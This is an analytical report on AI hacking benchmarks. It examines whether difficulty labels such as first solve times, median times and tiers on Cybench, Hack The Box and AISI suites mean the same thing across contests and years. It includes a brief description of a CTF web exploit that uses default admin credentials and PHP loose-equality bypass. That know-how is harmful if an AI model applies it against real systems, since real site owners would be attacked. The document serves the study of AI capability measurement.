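# Whether human-based difficulty scales for AI hacking tests stay comparable across benchmarks and years

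## How human difficulty became the measure of AI hacking ability

Human-based difficulty scales rate a test task by how hard people find it. In AI hacking tests, the rating is usually a time, such as 40 minutes of an expert's work, or a tier, such as "medium" or "expert". AI developers, governments and independent researchers run AI models on rated tasks, and since 2025 several of them have published charts on which the amount of human work a model can match rises from year to year. If 40 minutes represents more effort in one collection of tasks than in another, or represented more in 2022 than in 2026, part of the change on these charts comes from the ratings rather than the models.

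### Capture-the-flag challenges

Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which players break into deliberately weak systems or files to recover a hidden string of characters, the flag. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised CTF in 1996. In some contests, teams defend their own systems while attacking other teams' systems. AI evaluators mostly use the "jeopardy" format, in which organisers publish a set of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

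*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 such tasks from four competitions, describes one challenge from a Hong Kong contest. The player receives the source files of a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another checks the codes with PHP's loose equality operator, which an attacker can satisfy by sending a true/false value instead of a code. A player who spots both mistakes can log in, read the flag and submit it. A program then compares the submitted string with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. Scoring needs no human judge, which is a large part of the appeal of CTFs for anyone who wants to test many AI models cheaply.

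### Why a count of flags is not enough

The obvious score for a hacking test is the share of challenges that a model solves, but this depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the challenges, and the score alone can't separate the two. In March 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran AI tracks at two contests with the training company Hack The Box, a week apart. The entrants were agents, meaning AI models with software that lets them run commands. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that the best agent solved 19 of 20 challenges at the first contest and 20 of 62 at the second. The drop is better explained by the change in challenges than by a loss of ability within a week. The first contest offered only cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles that an agent could solve on its own machine, while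 most challenges at the second required work against remote machines.

Counts of solved tasks also stop distinguishing between agents that solve nearly all of them. Four of the seven agents at the first contest solved 19 out of 20, so their scores don't show which was better. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes the same effect in an evaluation published in February 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the strongest models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard tasks. Evaluators then move to harder tasks, and the new percentages can't be converted to the old scale.

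Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured task difficulty by how long the tasks take people. They work at METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided, and they wanted one measure that could cover both GPT-2, which managed tasks that take people a few seconds, and models that managed tasks of an hour or more. Human time is also easy to interpret, an advantage Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, calls legibility. A policymaker who hears that a model can complete a six-minute hacking task half the time knows roughly what that means, but would learn much less from "17.5% on Cybench".

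The approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is generally true. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average model success on their software tasks. In the 2024 Cybench tests, no model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and solve some that people find hard. AISI still prefers human times because it considers them more objective than the alternatives. That preference is fair, but it makes the measurement of models depend on which people were timed and under what circumstances.

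### The kinds of label

A solve-time label expresses a task's difficulty in minutes or hours of human work. Evaluators obtain the number in several ways, and some use a category instead.

- First solve time, or first blood, is the time from a challenge's release until the first team submits its flag. Zhang and colleagues use it for all of Cybench.
- Median participant time is what the middle participant needs. Hack The Box rates its challenges this way, according to Petrov and Volkov, and starts the clock when the participant first downloads the files or starts the challenge's server.
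- A timed baseline comes from people whom the evaluators recruit and time on the task. Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 of 169 tasks, and AISI has them for over a third of its hacking tasks.
- An estimated time is a judgement by a person or an AI model, with no clock running. Kwa and colleagues estimated their other 21 tasks. AISI likewise puts 14 hours of expert work on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network.
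- A difficulty tier is an ordered category such as easy, medium and hard. AISI has tiers that run from "technical non-expert" to "expert" according to the knowledge a task demands. Other tiers follow the audience of the contest: high school, university or professional.

### From labels to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues published their method for software tasks in March 2025, and by May Petrov and Volkov had applied it to hacking. The method adapts item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that exam designers use to place pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Exam designers estimate both from the pupils' answers, so a question that strong pupils keep missing is rated hard even if its author thought it was easy. Kwa and colleagues estimate only the model's ability. They fix each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human completion time, so the models'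 results cannot correct a wrong difficulty rating.

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Give every task in the suite (the fixed collection on which the models are to compete) a human time *t*. Where several people solved a task, Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of their times, so that solvers who needed 30 minutes and 2 hours produce a label of 1 hour.
2. Run the model on every task and record success or failure. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task.
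3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit chooses two numbers for each model, *h* and *β*. The second sets how steeply success falls with length.

4. Read off the horizon. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, or in the words of Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the human completion time at which the curve "intersects the 50% success probability threshold". For an 80% horizon, find the *t* at which the curve passes 0.8, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*.
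5. Repeat this for the leading models of each period, plot the logarithm of their horizons against release date and draw the best straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential, and the time in which it rises by a factor of two is the doubling time.

In an invented suite of thirty tasks, ten are labelled 15 minutes, ten 1 hour and ten 4 hours. A model solves 8 of the 15-minute tasks, 5 of the 1-hour tasks and 2 of the 4-hour tasks. The curve with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1 passes through all three success rates, so the model has a 50% horizon of 1 hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If a successor released twelve months later has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the horizon has doubled twice in a year, so the doubling time is six months.

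Measuring a model's horizon instead of counting its flags removes the dependence on the mix of easy and hard tasks, but makes the result depend on who set the times. In the example, adding ten more 15-minute tasks, of which the first model again solves eight, raises its share of flags captured from 50% to 57.5% although its ability has not changed. Its horizon stays at 1 hour. If the people who set the times had instead worked twice as fast, the three groups would be labeled 7.5, 30 and 120 minutes, and the model's horizon would drop to 30 minutes even though it solved the same tasks.

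Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon on their software tasks had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. Growth has since sped up, and AISI calculated from METR's later results that the 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

### When two labels are comparable

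Two labels are comparable when the same number stands for the same human effort. Three conditions have to hold.

Comparing solve times first requires the same rule for starting and stopping the clock. If organisers release a challenge at noon and a player opens it at three and submits the flag at four, the solve time is four hours from release but one hour from first access. The rule must also specify how to count people who never finish. On the longer software tasks in the METR study, 286 of 558 timed attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues average only the successful times. Treating the other 272 attempts differently would have produced different difficulty labels.

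To be comparable, the labels must also share a reference group, the people whose performance defines them. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's internal programming jobs both to the staff who maintained the code and to outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. In hacking, Petrov and Volkov recalculated their horizon with different shares of the top human teams counted as the experts. The horizon changed but kept the same order of magnitude, which is precise enough for a rough figure but not for a doubling time of a few months.

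The last condition is that people work with the same tools, team size and help from AI. A team that splits up a puzzle may finish sooner than one person would, and its solve time doesn't add up the hours each member worked. AI help has become the hardest of these to hold constant. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes CTF challenges that many participants, including some with a security background, failed to solve even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND finds that people without cyber expertise can solve all of them with newer AI agents. A solve time from such a session reflects the person and the AI together, so a difficulty label that omits the AI is incomplete.

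Difficulty tiers aren't based on time, so the first condition becomes a common rule for assigning tiers. The other two conditions still apply, because a label like "expert" always describes how hard a task is for particular people using particular tools.

### Across suites and across years

The conditions can fail across suites, when an hour in one collection does not represent the same difficulty as an hour in another. They can also fail across years, because the scale drifts if people come to solve an unchanged task faster or slower.

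Charts that pool several task collections depend on difficulty labels being comparable across them. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, combined five collections, ranging from terminal commands that take a second to Cybench tasks that took a day. Only Cybench came with recorded human times; Peters estimated the rest, mostly with AI help. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, received an automatic zero on every CTF task, so their horizons depend on the collections of short commands, while the horizons of the 2025 models depend largely on the CTFs. If the time labels were too long in one group or too short in the other, the slope of the trend from old models to new would be wrong.

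A chart from a single suite with frozen labels avoids most of these comparability problems. AISI's hacking trend uses one suite under one limit on computing effort, so only the timed and estimated labels within that suite need to agree. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* plots success rates on fixed sets of tasks within each tier. Success on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late that autumn. Because the tasks stayed the same, this rise does not depend on how "hard" is defined. The definition does matter for claiming that the tasks demand expert skill, or for comparing the results with another evaluator's expert tier.

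Comparability across years matters when evaluators add tasks whose difficulty labels come from a later generation of people and tools, and when a reader converts a model's horizon into human working time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research that covers models from 2019 onwards. The best of them reach a 50% horizon of about three hours of expert time. The models' success rates cannot establish whether an expert in 2019 would have needed the same three hours, or whether an expert in 2028 will.

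Comparing headline figures from different studies requires a difficulty scale that stays comparable across both benchmarks and years. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 could handle tasks that take humans six minutes. Models released less than a year later reached three hours, which is thirty times as long, or almost five doublings. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a doubling time of under three months. The Lyptus study, which used one method throughout, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Differences in the tasks and in how much computing effort each study allowed its models may explain some of the gap. Peters also suspected his own difficulty labels, because he had based them on the times of elite teams, who work much faster than the professionals in other studies.

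## What a recorded solve time measures

Contest software logs when the organisers opened a challenge, when a team downloaded the files or started the challenge's server, and when the team submitted the flag, but not what the players did in between. A solve time is the gap between two of these timestamps, so an evaluator who wants to know how much work a challenge took has to choose the two that best reflect that work, and then decide which team's timestamps to use.

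### One challenge under four clocks

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a difficulty label. A contest begins at noon on Friday, and the organisers release a cryptography challenge at 4 p.m. Five teams open it.

- Team A puts one player on it at 4.10 p.m. A second player joins at 4.40, and they submit the flag at 5.30.
- Team B opens it at 4.30 p.m., breaks off to work on other challenges and submits the flag at 9.30.
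- Team C opens it at 8 p.m., works until midnight, sleeps, starts again at 8 a.m. and submits the flag at 10.
- Teams D and E work on it for hours and never find the flag.

Some months later, an evaluator hires an experienced hacker, who works alone on the challenge without interruption and finds the flag in three hours.

| Clock | Label | What it includes besides work | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
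| Event start to first flag | 5 h 30 min | The four hours before release, and the ten minutes before team A opened the challenge | The second player's hours; every slower team |
| Release to first flag | 1 h 30 min | The ten minutes before team A opened the challenge | The second player's hours; every slower team |
| First access to flag, median solver | 5 h | Team B's work on other challenges | Teams D and E |
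| Recruited expert, timed alone | 3 h | Nothing | Differences between experts, and any expert who would have failed |

The longest label is almost four times the shortest, and none equals the 2 hours 10 minutes that team A's two players worked in total. If teams D and E count as slower than the other three, the median of the five teams is team C's 14 hours, which includes eight hours when its players were asleep.

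Real contests show gaps as large as these. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) measured the same teams' solve times from two starting points at a ten-day contest. The median team reached its first solve 13.6 hours after the event began, but only 0.32 hours (about 19 minutes) after first launching a challenge, so most of the longer figure is time before the players started work. The same caution applies to the medians in Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, which are also timed from the start of the event. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that these medians show when useful work happened rather than how skilled anyone was.

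Waiting distorts a first solve time much less than a median solve time. When hundreds of teams are playing, at least one will usually open a new challenge straight away. Teams also have a reason to hurry, since Zhang and colleagues note that the first to solve a challenge earns extra points or prizes, as well as prestige. The first-access clock that Hack The Box uses for its difficulty ratings also excludes the wait before a team begins, but it keeps running through meals, sleep and time spent on other challenges.

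Timing recruited experts gives the cleanest measure of effort, but it is also the most expensive method, which is one reason AISI has such times for only part of its suite. Recruited experts also work under a time limit, which was eight hours in RAND's study. A failure within the limit shows only that the task would have taken that person longer, if it was possible at all.

The first solve time recorded for a challenge may be an AI's. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that at the first of Palisade's two contests in March 2025, an AI agent named CAI captured the flag of one challenge four minutes before the fastest human team. An evaluator who copied that first solve time into a task suite as the human time would be mislabeling an AI's time.

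### Where Cybench's times come from

Cybench is the best-documented suite built on first solve times. The times for its 40 tasks range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, and the leaderboard on the Cybench website reports, for each model, the longest first solve time among the tasks that model solved. The times come from four competitions, and Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them differently for each.

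| Competition | Tasks | Teams | How the authors obtained the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Event start to flag, for the fastest of the eight teams that solved every challenge |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Release of the challenge to the automatic announcement of its first solve |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Event start to the automatic announcement of the first solve |
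| HKCert | 2 | 500+ | Event start, or a presumed release time, to an announcement that the organisers typed by hand |

Timing solves from the start of the event causes no error at Glacier, where the organisers released every challenge at once. Sekai released its challenges in waves, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted each wave's release time. HKCert also used waves, but its organisers didn't say which challenges were in each. For one of the two HKCert tasks, the website with the one-time codes described earlier, an announcement 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest credited four teams with the first solve. A second wave had come out at four hours, and the organisers had rated the challenge "easy", so Zhang and colleagues placed it in that wave and recorded 52 minutes. The guess is sensible, but if it is wrong, the recorded time should be more than five times as long. It also makes this first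 solve time depend partly on a difficulty rating, which is the kind of measure that first solve times are supposed to improve on.

The recorded Hack The Box times are upper limits on the true first solve times. The site showed when each team had solved each challenge but not which team was first, so the paper took timestamps from the eight teams that had solved every challenge and used the fastest for each one. This excludes, for example, a team of cryptographers that solved one challenge in ten minutes but failed another. The eight teams' times can't show how much faster the true first solve was.

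AI results weakly suggest that solve-time labels are not comparable across contests. Nine Cybench tasks have first solve times between 5 and 11 minutes: five from Hack The Box, three from Glacier and one from Sekai. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one unaided attempt at each. The models succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts on the Hack The Box tasks, but only 3 of 32 on the other four. If the labels meant the same thing in each contest, the two success rates should be closer. Hack The Box's labels could be too long, which would make its "9-minute" tasks easier than Glacier's. But the models may also have been better at Hack The Box's style of puzzle, and nine tasks are too few to tell.

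Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at tasks with solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, but their results list 31 successes in 88 attempts. Eight of the eleven tasks were solved by at least one model, which may be what they meant. Hack The Box tasks account for 28 of the 31 successes.

### Why a larger field gives a shorter first solve time

Even with perfect timestamps, a first solve time depends on how many teams were trying. The fastest of 4,000 runners will usually beat the fastest of 800 on the same course. A simple model gives the size of the effect.

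Suppose the times teams would need to solve a challenge are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let *m* be the median time and *σ* the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. If *m* is 10 hours and *σ* is 1, about two-thirds of teams would need between 3.7 and 27 hours.

Write *F*(*t*) for the share of teams that finish within time *t*. If *n* teams work independently, the chance that none of them has finished by *t* is

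$$P(\text{no flag by } t) = \left(1 - F(t)\right)^{n}$$

The middle value of the fastest time is the *t* at which this chance equals one half. Solving for *F* gives

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-1/n} \approx \frac{0.69}{n}$$

For 831 teams, *F*(*t*) is about 1 in 1,200, which lies 3.14 standard deviations below the centre of a bell curve. For 4,493 teams it is about 1 in 6,500, or 3.61 standard deviations below. A point *z* standard deviations below the centre corresponds to a time of

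$$t = m\,e^{-z\sigma}$$

If *m* is 600 minutes and *σ* is 1, the fastest team finishes in about 26 minutes in a contest with 831 teams, like Glacier's, and in about 16 minutes in one with 4,493, like Hack The Box's. A challenge of the same difficulty would therefore get a label 1.6 times as long in the smaller contest.

The ratio between the two contests is *e* to the power 0.46*σ*, so it grows with the spread, *σ*, but does not depend on the typical time.

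| Spread *σ* | Fastest of 831 | Fastest of 4,493 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 h 5 min | 1 h 39 min | 1.3 |
| 1 | 26 min | 16 min | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 min | 2.7 min | 2.0 |

Comparing the table's rows reveals a bigger problem than comparing its columns. All three rows describe a challenge that takes a typical team 10 hours, but at a contest of 831 teams its first solve time could be two hours or five minutes, depending on how much teams differ. Some challenges are laborious for everyone, while others depend on a trick that a few players already know, and one of those players will set the difficulty label. Members of fast human teams told Petrov and Volkov that they were professional players who recognised the standard techniques. A first solve time may therefore measure how rare a piece of knowledge is among the competitors as much as how long the work takes.

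*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how novices learn from CTFs, gives the mean and standard deviation of human solve times on five challenges. If those times are lognormal, the figures imply spreads between 0.5 and 1.0, so the value of 1 used above is at the high end. However, the groups were small, and the times cover only people who finished. Including those who gave up would widen the spread.

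The model also assumes that every registered team attempts the challenge, which is false. At Cyber Apocalypse 2025, 8,129 teams registered but only 3,994 solved at least one challenge. If the same 49% of teams took part at the two contests in the example, the fastest times would rise to about 32 and 20 minutes, but their ratio would hardly change. The ratio would change if the share of serious teams differed between the contests. If most of the extra 3,662 teams at the larger contest were beginners, they would have almost no chance of being first, and the two contests would produce nearly the same label. The fastest time depends on the number of strong teams, which contest organisers don't publish.

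Teams' solve times are probably not independent either, because teams that rely on the same public tool or the same old write-up of a similar puzzle tend to finish at similar times. A field of 4,493 is therefore effectively smaller than it looks. Solve times also have a lower limit, since even a player who sees the answer at once has to download the files and type. Differences in field size should therefore matter less for labels of a few minutes than for those of an hour or longer.

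When the model is applied to Cybench, how a solve time was recorded can matter more than how many teams competed. Among eight teams drawn at random, the fastest would take about two and a half hours on the 10-hour challenge. The eight teams behind the Hack The Box times were far from random, so their fastest time should fall between that and the 16 minutes expected for the fastest team in the whole field. This range is wide enough to reverse the comparison, giving Hack The Box longer labels than Glacier for equally hard tasks, which would fit the AI results. HKCert's other task is labelled 32 minutes because that is when the organisers announced that ten teams had solved it. If the tenth of 500 teams had only just finished, the model with a spread of 1 puts the first solve at about 13 minutes.

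Peters, who used Cybench's first solve times in his own study, later plans to pay a security expert to estimate how long a professional would need, and to reconcile those estimates with the first solve times. No single conversion factor can do this, because in the table above the typical time in a field of 831 is about 5 times the fastest when the spread is 0.5 and more than 100 times when it is 1.5. He would have to reconcile the two task by task, preferably using the times of the second, tenth and hundredth teams as well as the first.

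### What happens to the people who never finish

Median solve times are mostly independent of how many teams compete. Adding teams makes the median more precise but doesn't tend to lower it. Its weakness is that it excludes teams that never submit a flag, since they have no solve time.

The median solver of an easy challenge is an ordinary team, because nearly everyone finishes, while the median solver of a hard one is among the best teams, because only they finish. The reference group therefore changes between tasks in the same contest. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* shows this on a small scale. On the CorpoFeed challenge, beginners averaged 3 hours, intermediates 1.7 and experts 0.6. No beginner has a recorded time on the harder KDF_Dream, so its overall mean of 3.25 hours comes only from more skilled people and is barely longer than the beginners' mean on CorpoFeed.

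Under the lognormal model, this can compress a scale badly. For example, suppose one challenge would take a typical team 10 hours and another would take 40, both with a spread of 1, but no team spends more than five hours on either.

| | Easier challenge | Harder challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time if everyone kept going | 10 h | 40 h |
| Share of teams that finish within five hours | 24% | 2% |
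| Median time of those that finish | 3.1 h | 3.8 h |
| Fastest of 831 teams | 26 min | 1 h 44 min |

A fourfold difference in difficulty shrinks to a difference of about a fifth in the median solver's time. The share of teams that finish still separates the challenges clearly, and so does the first solve time, which keeps the full ratio of four. This advantage of first solve times, which need only one team to succeed, partly offsets their other faults. A median-solver label on a hard challenge should include the solve rate, because without it the challenge will look easier than it is.

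A challenge that no team solves has no first solve time, so it cannot enter a suite like Cybench, and the scale omits the hardest problems that organisers set. Times near the top of the scale are also harder to interpret. Cybench's longest, 24 hours 54 minutes, belongs to a cryptography challenge from SekaiCTF 2022. The challenge was surely hard, since no team solved it for a full day, but the recorded time doesn't show whether the first team to solve it worked for 25 hours or started on the second morning and needed three.

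### How the choice of experts moved Palisade's horizon

Evaluators with a contest's full log can choose the reference group themselves. Petrov and Volkov had such a log for Cyber Apocalypse 2025 and timed the human teams by Hack The Box's first-access clock. The contest was open to everyone from casual players to professionals, so they had to decide whose times to use. They measured a team's expertise by its leaderboard position.

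The paper describes its main result inconsistently. According to the text, AI agents could solve challenges that take "a median CTF participant" about an hour, but the supporting chart's caption reads "top 1% human teams". The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes the chart as having the median human solve time along its axis and a horizon marked at 1.3 hours. Most plausibly, Petrov and Volkov selected the top 1% of teams and took the median time within that group. That would be about 80 teams if they counted all registered teams, or 40 if they counted only those that solved something.

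On this reading, the text understates the agents' abilities. Challenges that take a leading team 1.3 hours should take an ordinary participant longer, so the agents' time horizon, measured in ordinary participants' time, should be well above an hour.

Petrov and Volkov anticipated part of this objection. In the recalculation mentioned earlier, the horizon kept a similar order of magnitude whatever share of the top teams they counted as experts.

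That stability is surprising under the lognormal model. With a spread of 1, the median time of the fastest 1% of teams is one-thirteenth of the median for all teams, so widening the group from the top 1% to everyone should lengthen the labels and the horizon about thirteenfold. The effect may be smaller for three reasons. First, the spread may be less than 1; at 0.5, the factor is under four. Second, a team's leaderboard position reflects its results on 62 challenges, so the top 1% overall will not be the fastest 1% on each. Third, when the group widens, slower teams add their times to the easy challenges but mostly fail the hard ones, so the labels on the hard challenges change little. The horizon can therefore stay stable even if it matters who counts as an expert, because teams that fail a challenge are left out of its label.

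Selecting experts by leaderboard position also makes their solve times look too short. Teams rank high partly because they solved these particular challenges, and speed breaks ties, so some of the top 1% will have been lucky and would be slower on a fresh set of challenges. Ranking teams by their results at earlier contests would avoid this. The times are also for teams rather than individuals, and the 8,129 registered teams had 18,369 players, an average of 2.3 each.

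Two estimates can be of a similar order of magnitude and still differ almost tenfold. At the 5.7-month doubling time that the Lyptus study found, a tenfold difference equals about 19 months of AI progress.

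## Whether difficulty tiers mean the same thing in different places and years

Many hacking tasks have no solve time, only a tier such as "easy", "medium" or "hard". Tiers avoid the problems of measuring solve times, but they don't specify who would find a task "medium". Contest organisers and AI evaluators assign tiers in several ways, most of which make the tier specific to one group of people at one time.

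### How a task gets its tier

| Basis of the tier | What it depends on | Would the same task keep its tier at another contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Author's rating before the event | The players the author has in mind | Only if the next author expects similar players |
| Points that fall with each solve | How many teams enter and how good they are | No |
| Players' votes | Who votes, and when | Not reliably |
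| Median solve time | The people who finish | Yes, if the cut-offs are in minutes and the players are similar |
| Audience or experience needed | A description of a person | Yes, in principle |

A challenge author's difficulty rating is a guess by someone who already knows the solution. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of two earlier task collections, in which organisers set the points for each challenge before anyone played.

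Many contests lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it. For example, a challenge might start at 500 points and lose 8 with each solve, down to a minimum of 100. If one team in a hundred solved it, it would end at 436 points in a contest with 831 teams, the size of GlacierCTF, and at 140 in one with 4,493, the size of Cyber Apocalypse 2024. An evaluator who converted points into tiers would rate the same challenge hard in the smaller contest and easy in the larger one. Using the share of teams that solved it would remove the effect of contest size, but not that of the teams' skill.

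Organisers also change how they spread points across challenges. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, writes that KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have widened the gap between their highest and lowest point values, so that a single challenge that AI can't solve can decide the contest. Points from those events aren't comparable with points from events that use a narrower range.

Users of the contest directory CTFtime (2026) vote on the weight of a whole event, not on single tasks, and their votes mix difficulty with enjoyment. One event in March 2026 ended with a weight of 93.33 out of 100, though one voter gave it 1, apparently as a joke. Another gave it 60 and complained that all but three challenges were "sloppable", meaning that AI could solve them with little human thought.

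Only tiers based on audience or experience are absolute, meaning they don't depend on who took part. They are also the hardest to check, because to confirm that a task needs ten years of experience, an evaluator would have to give it to people with five years and show that they fail.

### Three schemes side by side

Hack The Box sorts its tasks into easy, medium, hard and insane. Its ratings are based on the median solve times described earlier, but Petrov and Volkov don't give the cutoff times between levels. A challenge that nobody has played has no median time, so its first rating has to be a judgement.

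In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combine existing task collections and sort the tasks by intended audience. The five levels are very easy (beginners and high-school students), easy (novices who know the basic concepts), medium (university students of cybersecurity), hard (working professionals such as penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems) and very hard (elite researchers and competitors).

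The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses four tiers based on experience. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical skill but little or no security knowledge. An apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten.

The two scales place the same people at different heights.

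| Person | CAIBench level | AISI tier |
|---|---|---|
| High-school student new to security | Very easy (1st of 5) | Technical non-expert (1st of 4) |
| University student of cybersecurity | Medium (3rd of 5) | Technical non-expert or apprentice |
| Penetration tester, two years in the job | Hard (4th of 5) | Apprentice (2nd of 4) |
| Penetration tester, six years in the job | Hard (4th of 5) | Practitioner (3rd of 4) |

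In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice tasks. By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and during 2025 a model completed an expert task for the first time. A reader using CAIBench's tiers could fairly describe the apprentice result as 50% on tasks for working professionals, which sounds like a much bigger achievement.

AISI's own definition also varies. Its glossary gives an apprentice one to three years of experience, while its summary of results gives less than one. AISI has also changed schemes. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2024 it sorted contest tasks by audience into high-school, university and professional levels. Much of the high-school and university levels would now fall into the lowest tier, so the 2024 percentages can't be added to the newer chart unless someone re-rates the old tasks.

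The top tiers of different evaluators don't match any better. On Irregular's fixed set of hard tasks, models' success rate reached roughly 60% by late autumn 2025. AISI, whose data stop that October, describes models as just beginning to complete its expert tasks. Models released in the last weeks of the year may explain some of the difference, but Irregular's "hard" tasks are probably easier than AISI's "expert" tasks.

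Experience and time are also different measures of difficulty. A flaw that a veteran can exploit in ten minutes may take ten years of experience to recognise. AISI rates the same suite both ways, and its results allow a rough conversion. Its 50% time horizon, based on experts' estimates, passed one hour by mid-2025, a few months before the best models reached an average of 50% on apprentice tasks. For AI models, a typical apprentice task therefore seems to be about as hard as a task that takes an expert somewhat more than an hour, though the same conversion may not hold for people.

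### Tiers against solve times

Few tasks have both a tier and a recorded time. Those described by Zhang and colleagues overlap heavily.

| Tier | Tasks | Time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | InterCode-CTF | 3.5 min on average | The collection's authors solved the tasks themselves |
| University, highest difficulty | Cell, from the NYU CTF dataset | About 45 min | Zhang and colleagues judged it comparable to a Cybench task with this first solve time |
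| Professional contest, "easy" | The website with one-time codes, from HKCert | 52 min | First solve time, partly inferred from the "easy" rating |
| Professional contest, all ratings | All 40 Cybench tasks | 2 min to 24 h 54 min | First solve times |

An "easy" task in one contest therefore has a longer time than the task that resembles another contest's hardest. The comparison is rough because one time rests on a judgement and the other on a guessed release time. If the guessed release time is wrong, the mismatch can only be larger.

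The word "professional" separates tasks even less. One of the 40 Cybench tasks is comparable to Cell, a university-level task, and 18 of the others have shorter first solve times than that one. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues include 38 of the 40 in CAIBench and rate them from "very easy" upwards, so some tasks are described as professional-level in one publication and suitable for beginners in another. Both descriptions can be right, since a contest for professionals may include warm-up puzzles. A claim that a model "solves professional-level tasks" could therefore be based only on warm-up puzzles.

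Real solve times also show how far apart two "medium" tiers can be. Suppose the organisers of GlacierCTF and SekaiCTF had each ranked their Cybench tasks by first solve time and called the fastest third easy, the middle third medium and the slowest third hard.

| Tier | GlacierCTF 2023 (9 tasks) | SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 to 9 min | 11 min to 1 h |
| Medium | 29 to 51 min | 1 h 25 min to 4 h 4 min |
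| Hard | 1 h 24 min to 2 h 39 min | 5 h 30 min to 24 h 54 min |

Glacier's medium tasks have a median time of 45 minutes, while Sekai's have a median of about 2 hours 35 minutes, 3.4 times as long. All of Glacier's medium tasks would be easy at Sekai, and its hard tasks roughly match Sekai's medium ones. The two contests had similar timing methods and field sizes, so these explain little of the difference. The tiers are invented, though, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks to cover a range of difficulties, not to represent each contest, so the gap between the full contests could be larger or smaller.

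### How "medium" can move from year to year

A tier defined relative to one contest's tasks can also shift between editions of that contest. The median Sekai task in Cybench took 5 hours 29 minutes in 2022 and 1 hour 35 minutes in 2023. The difference may reflect which tasks Zhang and colleagues picked, since Cybench includes only four from 2022 and eight from 2023.

AI gives organisers a new reason to change their challenges. If a model can solve the medium ones from a single prompt, an organiser may write harder ones and still call them medium. Suppose a contest's medium challenges take people an hour in 2023 and two hours in 2026. If the best model of each year solves half of them, AI ability appears to have stalled, although the time horizon has doubled.

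Organisers and sponsors describe pressure from AI, but they don't all respond by raising the difficulty. Debono, who works for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests, writes that since the release of GPT-5.5, AI can solve anything players used to consider medium-hard from one prompt. He thinks organisers can't keep up by writing harder challenges, and that trying to do so makes contests less fun. OtterSec has instead committed $100,000 to new formats. In his example, teams took apart a shooting game and wrote bots to beat one another's. Such a contest ranks teams but produces no solves or first solve times, so it would be hard to place on either kind of difficulty scale. Debono has an interest in these formats because OtterSec also publishes contest software built for this style of scoring, and his statement about medium-hard challenges is an impression, not a measurement.

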